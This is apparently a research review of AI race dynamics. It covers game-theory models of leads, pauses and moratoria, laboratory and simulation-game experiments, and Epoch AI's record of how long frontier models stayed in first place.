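### How much time a lead buys

A companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines what happens when a leader stops. The leader and follower are now countries. The follower advances in two ways: through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G, and the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, the follower draws level after:

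(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

A leader can therefore pause for longer than the length of its lead before the follower catches up. Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace, with 80% of its progress coming from what it learns from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and slows towards the speed of its own research, so it needs about 12 months to catch up. If all its progress came from its own research, it would need only six.

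For AI companies, this implies that a leader can pause for longer before its rivals catch up if they depend heavily on distillation or other copying than if they are strong researchers. Gan estimated the 80% figure from assumptions rather than measured data. Gan assumed a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, again from the AI Futures Project, and calculated how much learning from the leader would be needed to produce both. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, gives 81%.

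A leader's safety buffer is the time it could pause before the follower catches up. The leader can use up this buffer without losing first place, by advancing more slowly than the follower. The buffer also shrinks during a joint pause if both countries keep adding computing power. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of a joint pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it restarted after one year and 5.7 months after two. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months at the beginning of the pause.

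How much a pause by the leader reduces risk depends on whether the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader completes its takeoff. In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a joint pause of the same length. This case assumes that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes its takeoff, perhaps because it can then defend against the other's AI. If the follower's development instead remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, pausing helps much less, and even a joint 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%, compared with 7% in the main case.

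### When a state would agree to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant work. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes full precautions. Pausing reduces a state's chance of winning but does not rule it out. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is:

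1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. Δ is the frontrunner's advantage, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, even a slight advantage makes the frontrunner nearly certain to win.

A state's threshold for pausing is how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the benefit of a safe win, before the state prefers to pause. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1. It compares evenly matched states with a case where the frontrunner has an advantage of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Racing while the other state pauses is worth as much as an extra advantage of 0.15.

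| State | Threshold if the rival pauses | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, when level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Frontrunner, 0.2 ahead | Below zero (always pauses) | 1.4 |
| Laggard, 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A larger advantage makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. The frontrunner will probably win even if it is careful, so it gains little by taking risks. The laggard has more to gain. When it is 0.2 behind, its chance of winning is 12% if both pause and 38% if it races while the frontrunner pauses. At that gap, if a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

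A mutual moratorium requires both states to agree, so it depends on the more reluctant one. In the table, evenly matched states could sustain a moratorium if they considered a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. With the frontrunner 0.2 ahead, this threshold rises to 3.6. A lead can therefore make the leader more likely to show restraint while making an agreement less likely.

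### Why the models disagree

In most of these models, a race becomes more dangerous when winning is worth more compared with coming second. Higher enmity has this effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, as does a more decisive contest in Gan's and a larger winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues'. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is a partial exception. If a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits, racing together becomes less rewarding, which makes pacing possible at a lower hazard.

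The models differ on whether a greater danger slows the race. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues, a large enough danger does slow it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that increasing the danger does not. Tan's model has two equal players, and each decides whether to deploy a powerful AI first or let the other do so. Suppose that the AI is worth 2, costs 1 to deploy and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that gives each player a loss of 10. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.4. Letting the rival deploy is worth −2, because the player who waits faces the same risk and gets none of the benefit. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers to go first. Raising the loss from a disaster to 100 makes both options worse by the same amount, so each player still prefers to go first.

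Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy just as early and with the same chance of disaster. A player who waits therefore loses the prize without making disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's restraint can lead its rival to slow down too, so the size of the disaster matters. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute Tan's assumption, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, an opponent's decision to race depends partly on what the other player does, whereas Tan's model treats it as fixed.

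Tan also considers players who think their own safety work is better than their rival's. The worse the potential disaster, the more reason these players have to deploy first. A follower with this belief might respond to a rival's large lead by speeding up to prevent a disaster, even if it had little hope of profit.

The models also disagree about transparency. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing each other's capabilities generally makes teams less safe, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model decide only once, so they can use information about a close rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep adjusting their speed, so each can make its restraint depend on what it sees the other do. AI companies make repeated decisions, which favours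 Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion. However, a final decision about whether to release a model before a rival does is closer to the single choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The models also differ on whether a larger lead makes the leader more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it always does, until the leader reaches full safety. There is one prize, and the leader needs to finish only slightly ahead to win it, so it uses the rest of its lead to take precautions. The same logic makes the frontrunner cautious in Roussel and colleagues' model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits continue to depend on the size of the gap, so a leader loses profit whenever its rival gets closer. A company that expects one decisive breakthrough should therefore be more willing to use a large lead to take precautions than one that earns its money from staying ahead year after year.

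None of these models includes the discouragement effect, because each assumes either that research costs the follower nothing or that the follower's capability is fixed from the start. If a follower reduced its spending after falling behind, it would take longer to catch up, so the leader's safety buffer would last longer than the formulas imply. If a large lead instead prompted the follower to spend more, the buffer would run out sooner.

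## Experiments and simulation games with human players

An economist modeling a race specifies how the follower reasons, while in a laboratory race real people play the firms and make their own decisions. In the most detailed of these experiments, players who were slightly behind kept competing and players who were far behind gave up. Only one experiment discussed here also let players choose between safe and unsafe work, and it provides weak evidence on how falling behind affects safety.

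### Races for a patent

For *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 two-player races with 94 people in Montreal. In each round, each player invested 0, 1 or 2 units. The first to reach 16 points won a prize worth five Canadian dollars, and the loser still paid for their investments. If both players invested in the same round, each got a bonus point, which represented knowledge leaking between firms. Kassab and Xie assigned the starting positions, with players starting level, 2 points apart or 4 points apart.

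The game is based on the step-by-step race of Fudenberg and colleagues. In theory, as in that race, tied players invest the maximum, players 2 or more points behind quit, and leaders then cut their investment to 1 unit a round.

People followed this pattern loosely. Tied players invested about 1.7 units a round on average, leaders 1.5 and followers 0.9. But followers didn't quit as early as they should have, and leaders didn't reduce their investment as much as they should have.

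| Gap in points | Followers investing nothing | Followers investing the maximum | Leaders investing the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

Followers who were 5 or more points behind invested nothing 94% of the time. This may be partly because players who rarely invest soon fall far behind. Comparing pairs by their assigned starting positions avoids that problem, and the results also suggest that larger gaps reduce investment. In the longer races, pairs who started level wasted 27% of what they could have earned together, mostly by investing too much. Pairs who started 2 points apart wasted 20%, and those who started 4 points apart wasted 14%.

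Players' choices also moved closer to the theory's predictions in the second half of each session, so some of their early persistence was probably due to inexperience. AI companies have far fewer races to learn from than these players did.

An older experiment, *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002), gives the theory less support. It tested a model by Harris and Vickers in which progress depends partly on luck and leaders work harder than followers. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except when the followers were a long way behind. The model also implies that a widening gap should leave the leader close to a monopoly, but this did not happen. Players who were level did invest more near the finish, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so being level may not have been the reason.

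The role of luck might explain some of the difference between the two experiments. In Kassab and Xie's race, a unit of investment always produces the same progress, so a follower can work out when it can no longer win. When progress is uncertain, a follower can always hope to catch up. AI research looks more like the uncertain race, which is a reason not to expect AI companies to quit when the gap reaches a particular size.

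*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on the step-by-step innovation behind the inverted U. Players paid for research that moved their technology up one step. The experimenters made competition fiercer by reducing what two players earned when their technology was level. Fiercer competition made level players invest more and followers invest less, as the theory predicts. But neither the theory nor the experiments show what happens as a lead grows.

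Leads may also affect cooperation. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could do their research jointly. Players who started level cooperated more often than those who started unequal, but they stopped as the finish approached. The first result fits Roussel and colleagues' conclusion that a lead makes an agreement harder to reach. The second suggests that even an agreement between equals may not last.

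### An AI race with safe and unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

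Unsafe moves also earned more points in the round itself, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. But they could lead to a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only winners and tied players faced this risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, someone who won after playing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing all their points from the race.

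These rules reward matching the opponent. With a 60% maximum, two players who always play Safe can expect 59 points each, and two who always play Unsafe can expect 27. A player who always plays Safe against an opponent who always plays Unsafe can expect about 5.

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, the 60% and 90% groups both played Unsafe about 56% of the time.

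The researchers added the 10% group later, after noticing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time. But its members took part on later dates, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

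The claim in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, one the researchers had not committed to in advance. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 people to estimate how the odds of an Unsafe move varied with the previous round's moves and each player's position.

The clearest result concerns the opponent's last move. In the fullest version of the regression, its coefficient is about 0.6, which means that an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe, that is a rise to about 65%. (This is the figure for players who had themselves just played Safe.)

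When both players had just played Safe, a player one step ahead had estimated odds of playing Unsafe 26% lower than one who was level (the coefficient for position is −0.296 per step, p = 0.048). The regression lets the effect of position vary with the last moves, and adding up its coefficients gives a different effect for each combination of moves.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an Unsafe move per extra step ahead |
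|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

After making an Unsafe move, players were more likely to play Unsafe again if they were ahead and less likely if they had fallen behind. This could be because some people prefer Unsafe moves throughout the game, and those moves put them ahead.

Even the figure for two Safe moves is significant only in the version that also accounts for each player's first move of the race. Without that adjustment, it is −0.238 (p = 0.113). Two simpler versions, which estimate one effect of position for all situations, give small positive coefficients, so they show no sign that followers were less safe. The type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered allows for some pairs being less safe in general. In that model, the coefficients for position and for the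 opponent's last move both narrowly miss significance, and the latter falls to 0.28. Some of the apparent copying may therefore have come from pairs that played Unsafe a lot anyway.

Preregistration matters because a p-value is easy to interpret only when the researchers chose the test before seeing the data. If they try several versions of the test with many terms after their main predictions have failed, a result just under 0.05 is not very surprising. The word "drives" in the title is also too strong, because nobody assigned players to be ahead or behind during the race, and the paper itself warns against reading the associations as causal.

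The experiment also cannot show whether a lead discourages followers or makes them try harder, and a larger sample would not fix this. A player who loses the race can't suffer a setback, and an Unsafe move always earns 1.4 points more than a Safe one. A follower who has given up on the prize should therefore play Unsafe for the extra points, but a follower who still hopes to catch up has reason to play Unsafe too. In a patent race, giving up means spending nothing, so it is easy to distinguish from trying to catch up.

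Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population using four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. The simulation roughly reproduces the differences between the groups. This supports the idea that people copy each other, but it isn't evidence for the claim about falling behind, because none of the strategies takes account of position. At the 90% maximum, the copying strategy that starts Safe does best. Against an Unsafe opponent, it stays half a step behind for the whole race, loses, and never faces the setback.

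### Small prizes, private risks and single players

Participants in the AI race experiment received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. Kassab and Xie's players earned an average of about 29 Canadian dollars for two hours. These sums are enough to make most people pay attention to the rules. People may gamble more readily for these sums than they would with a company at stake, but a very large prize could also tempt them into risks that £2 would not, so the overall effect is hard to know.

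Reckless players in the AI race experiment could also hurt only themselves, so the experiment leaves out the temptation, present in Gan's model, to take risks that others partly bear. It also leaves out a possible restraint, since some people who would gamble with their own money would refuse to endanger strangers. Losing the race was completely safe in the experiment, but a real company in second place can still build something dangerous.

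Each player decided alone, with two minutes for each move, whereas a company has safety staff who can object to a release and investors who can demand one.

The experiments' most important limitation for studying large leads may be that players knew the value of the prize from the start. A lead could change their odds of winning but not their estimate of what winning was worth. The experiments therefore could not show whether a large lead spurs rivals on by raising that estimate, which is one of the main ways it might do so.

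### Simulation games

Simulation games give players many more options. In Intelligence Rising, usually played by 8 to 12 people, teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. They race towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years, and a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which technologies to research, openly or in secret. A facilitator works out the results of everyone's moves together, partly by rolling dice.

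*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. In "quite a few games", when one side was about to win, the runner-up attacked instead of speeding up or quitting. The attacker was usually a government allied with a company from its own country, and a typical attack was a cyber operation to halt or steal the leader's project. Some games ended in military conflict, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, so a lead could disappear late in the game.

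The rules of patent-race experiments do not let players sabotage or steal from each other. If real developers would do so in response to a rival's lead, a very large lead could be less secure than a moderate one, because it gives rivals more reason to attack.

A lead did not make players cautious at the end of the game. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to delay over safety concerns, and no team ever did. Companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research into capabilities until shortly before the end. In some games, players paused development earlier, and the facilitators thought those games often turned out better.

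When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. Gan's model predicts the opposite, because a lab that shares everything immediately can't get ahead. In the game, a company could still be first to build on the shared research, which may be why the companies raced anyway.

These observations can reveal responses that a model has left out, but they are poor evidence of how often those responses would occur. No one randomly gave some teams a large lead and others a small one, so there is nothing to compare the attacks with. The paper gives their frequency only as "quite a few", and facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators also helped design the game, ruled on what happened in it and co-wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that the facilitators regularly compared notes, so their impressions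 are not independent.

The rules probably encouraged haste as well. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the final turn. A team that delayed then had no later turn in which to benefit, unlike a real company that delays a release by three months. Still, at least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to, and one might have expected a few of them to wait.

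Facilitators could give many groups the same scenario, tell a randomly chosen half that their main rival was level with them and the other half that it was a year ahead, and record what each group did next.

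## How long leading models have stayed ahead

Researchers can measure the leads that companies have had, but they need a game to study how rivals would respond to a chosen lead, such as one year. Epoch AI's record of past leads, based on ECI scores, begins in 2023.

### How the index works

No single benchmark can compare models released several years apart. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through models that have taken both. Exam designers commonly use the same technique, item response theory, to compare candidates who sat different exams. Epoch AI's version comes from "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", a paper by Ho and colleagues, according to the online reference page *Epoch Capabilities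 Index (ECI)*.

Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 150 should score 50% and a model at 155 should score 73%, so the benchmark separates them well. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, both should score above 99%, and the scores would be almost no help in telling which is better.

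Epoch AI starts with only a large, incomplete table of scores and looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce it. Since the formula uses only the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D), adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores. The size of a point is also arbitrary. Epoch AI sets both the zero point and the size of a point by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

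A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this term for the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

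### Days at the top

In July 2026, Epoch AI published the longest leads since GPT-4's release.

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

The seven-week median covers the 17 models that led between GPT-4 and June 2026. (Epoch AI's later data date Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that overtook o1, six days later, which would make o1's lead 104 days.)

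In the July count, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was still in first place. By 1 September, Epoch AI had revised its scores, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was slightly ahead. Under the revised scores, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 47 days, and Fable 5 then led for 84 days, until Claude Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September. Fable 5.1 led for two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, though only to businesses at first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Fable 5.1's lead would be longer if only models open to everyone were counted.

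Astra stayed at or near the top for 67 days. By late October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.2 passed both on 9 November. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, so Fable 5.2 was alone in first place for about eight days at most. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes both models as topping the index. With the September scores and these later releases included, the median of the 19 completed leads since GPT-4's is still seven weeks.

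Counting leads by model overstates how often the leading company changed, because a company that releases a better model ends its own model's lead. In nine of the 20 changes at the top between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2, the leading company overtook its own model. OpenAI held first place for 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025, each time with a series of models. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days. The median length of a company's lead is about 11 weeks.

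GPT-4's 352 days are still the longest lead on this count, but they are 1.6 times as long as the next-longest instead of 3.6 times. A rival deciding whether to hurry probably cares more about which company is ahead than about which of that company's models is. The seven-week median therefore makes leads look more temporary than they have been, and it overstates the case for applying contest models in which an early win soon stops mattering.

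### Converting points into months

Dividing a model's lead in points by the frontier's normal rate of progress converts the lead to time. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days. In its July scores, GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 155.07, a lead of 6.22 points, or a little over five months. The standard version of GPT-5.2 had 153.75 and Gemini 3 Pro had 153.43, a lead of only 0.32 points, or about eight days.

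GPT-5.5 Pro led its closest rival, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (156.31), by 4.3 months. Its lead over Google was larger.

The table uses Epoch AI's September scores and covers every model that reached the top between September 2024 and August 2026. Each margin is the model's lead over the best model from any other company at the time of release.

| Model | Margin in points | Margin as days of progress | Days at the top | Days until another company passed its score |
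|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 6.6 | 173 | 96 | 130 |
| o1 | 7.5 | 196 | 104 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 51 | 16 | 16 |
| o3 | 2.4 | 63 | 55 | 216 |
| o3-pro | 1.7 | 44 | 58 | 161 |
| GPT-5 | 3.1 | 81 | 61 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 3.4 | 88 | 42 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 72 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 52 | 56 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.2 | 32 | 28 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.6 | 93 | 49 | 96 |
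| GPT-5.5 Pro | 5.8 | 151 | 47 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 20 | 84 | 86 |

GPT-5.5 Pro was five months ahead of every rival but lost first place in under seven weeks, while Fable 5 was 20 days ahead and kept first place for 12 weeks. Across the 13 models, margin and days at the top are moderately correlated (0.54), but only because of o1-mini and o1. The margin is not correlated with how long another company took to pass the model's score (−0.06). Errors in the scores would hide a weak relationship in so small a sample, but these margins would still have been poor predictors of when a rival would catch up.

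Converting points into months also depends on the rate of progress used. At Mozilla's rate, which comes from the gap between closed and open-weight models, Fable 5.2's five-point jump equals two and a half months of progress. At the frontier's own rate, which is the more natural one to use, the jump equals 4.3 months.

However, progress in late 2026 may have been faster than the trend. Epoch AI's trend line projected a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored 174. Some of that excess is probably due to rescoring, but a lead of two and a half to four months seems a reasonable estimate. In GPT-4's time, when the frontier was gaining about six points a year, five points would have represented ten months of progress.

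### How much rests on small differences

GPT-4's long lead ended on a score difference much smaller than the uncertainty. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.51 (90% range roughly 122 to 129) and GPT-4 scored 126.19 (roughly 121 to 130). If GPT-4 were actually better than Claude 3 Opus, it would have led for 392 days, until OpenAI's own GPT-4 Turbo passed it, and no other company would have taken first place until June 2024. Epoch AI expects that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads.

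Scores also change after release, because every new model or benchmark changes the fit for all the others. In July, Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* that seven newly added benchmarks would feed into the index. It has also changed its statistical method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 when Lee analysed it to 169 by November, though the model was the same.

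A shift of that size matters little for a trend over several years, but it can change which models count as having led. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.29 points above Fable 5 in the July scores and 0.77 points below it in the September scores. Had the July order held, GPT-5.5 Pro would have led for 131 days, the longest run since GPT-4's, and Fable 5 would never have led. The list also uses current scores, which did not exist in 2024, when rivals were reacting to the tests and reputations of the time.

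GPT-4's record for the longest time in the lead is certain only for the period since 2023. Epoch AI's main dataset leaves out earlier models because few of them were given the same tests, though Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that any of them led for as long. However, an older Epoch AI dataset dates GPT-3.5 to 15 March 2022 and contains no better model until GPT-4, 364 days later. GPT-3.5's score in that dataset could be anywhere from 104 to 122, so Google's PaLM, released three weeks after GPT-3.5, may have been ahead of it. A year in first place might have been normal when only two or three companies were competing.

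The index is weakest on models that outsiders can't test. Epoch AI's July data list an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index for unreleased models, using mostly internal benchmarks. The reference page *Epoch AI* cautions that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Claude Fable 5's margin of 0.8 points may be a poor guide to how far ahead Anthropic was in the summer of 2026. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some of the requests that Fable 5's safeguards flag. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one independent evaluation, and that outsiders could not test the unreleased Claude Mythos 5.

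### What other rankings show

Artificial Analysis, the company that ran that evaluation, publishes a rival index that has the same companies in front as the ECI, but not always in the same order. In early September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 on that index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), while Astra led by two points on the ECI.

The disagreement was reversed in November, when the ECI had Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 alone in first place. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have cited a reputable ranking that put its own model first, and a neutral observer could have cited one that showed a tie.

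Artificial Analysis' scores change over time, as Epoch AI's do. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had saturated, added two harder tests and gave more weight to private questions, which developers cannot train on. It had delayed the update to keep the index stable during several big launches. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 that month to about 57 by November.

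These comparisons support the view that late 2026 was a close contest, and suggest that a lead of a point or two on any one index means little. They cover only a few months, so they can't confirm that GPT-4 led for 352 days.

### The speed-up of 2024

Around the time GPT-4 lost first place, the best models began to improve faster. Epoch AI's older analysis dates the change to April 2024 and estimates that the best score has risen 90% faster since then. METR's time horizons have also grown 40% faster since October 2024. In several economic models of research races, firms work hardest when no firm is far ahead, so the end of GPT-4's long lead might have caused the acceleration.

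The main alternative explanation is reasoning models, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

That comparison overstates how important reasoning models were at first. The 6-point figure is an average over two years, and the best score rose by only 0.3 points in the first year, while GPT-4 led. In the year after Claude 3 Opus, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 11 points, from 126.5 to 137.6. Much of the speed-up therefore occurred in models that did not use reasoning, which is the best evidence in these data that competition had an effect.

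It is not strong evidence, because the frontier score stays flat until a model beats the top score, however fast other developers are improving. GPT-4 started about three points above the trend for its time, and the slow year that followed partly reflected that jump. The older analysis is less affected by this problem because it includes models from 2022, so it counts the jump as part of the slower period.

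The timing within individual companies is harder to explain by competition. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist (2024) argues that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024 and that Anthropic's pace similarly doubled only in late 2025. Epoch AI's September scores fit this argument. OpenAI's best score rose by about 3 points in the 17 months after GPT-4 and by 25 points in the 19 months after o1-mini. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and by about 23 points a year from then until Fable 5.

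If losing or gaining first place made companies progress faster, Anthropic should also have sped up in 2024, when it took the lead from OpenAI twice. A new training method that one company mastered a year before the other explains the pattern better. Competition may still have affected how soon each company adopted the method, and public scores cannot rule that out. Others dispute Nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic's later speed-up, which they attribute to AI agents helping with the research.

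Faster progress alone would also have shortened leads. At 6 points a year, the frontier takes six months to cover a 3-point margin, and at 14 points a year it takes eleven weeks. Short leads and rapid progress would have appeared together after 2024 even if close competition had not made any company work harder.

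## How rivals catch up with a leading model

In Epoch AI's scores, the size of a model's lead barely predicted how soon another company would pass it. How the leader got ahead may matter more. A rival can work out a new training method from hints or hire someone who knows it, but neither will help much if the leader has ten times as many chips.

### What rivals learn from a release

Once a company releases a model, its rivals know that the result is possible. Before that, they have to decide whether to spend months on an approach that might never work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold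 2. A leader can hide that a result is possible only by keeping the model secret. Even when followers know it is possible, they still have to find a method that works.

Published research gives followers only part of the leader's method, because the leader chooses what to publish and can leave out training data, settings and failed experiments. The leader also reads what followers publish, so open research speeds up both sides and narrows the gap only if followers have more to learn from it than the leader does.

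Staff who move to a rival know much of what their former employer left out of its papers, such as which experiments failed, even if they are forbidden to take documents. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but many others move to the companies with the most money. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A follower that hires the right person still needs enough computing power to use what they know.

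### Computing power and cheaper training

A leader has little need to hide how much computing power it has, because knowing about a data centre doesn't help a rival that can't build one. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI points out that even if a follower understood a new model completely on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn enough from others to skip their own research.

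US export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to buy the best chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover sales of chips but not remote use.

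Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4's score by seven points in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 came out, using about a sixth of the training computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 0.3 points of GPT-5 in April 2026, less than nine months after GPT-5 came out, using about a seventh of the training computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and some of the savings may come from training on other models' outputs.

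Cheaper training makes it easier to match an old model, but it doesn't necessarily bring a follower closer to the newest one, because the leader can use the same methods. If both companies become twice as efficient, a leader with ten times as much computing power keeps that advantage.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason in a chain of thought, a series of steps written before the answer. It also published a few complete chains of thought and charts showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

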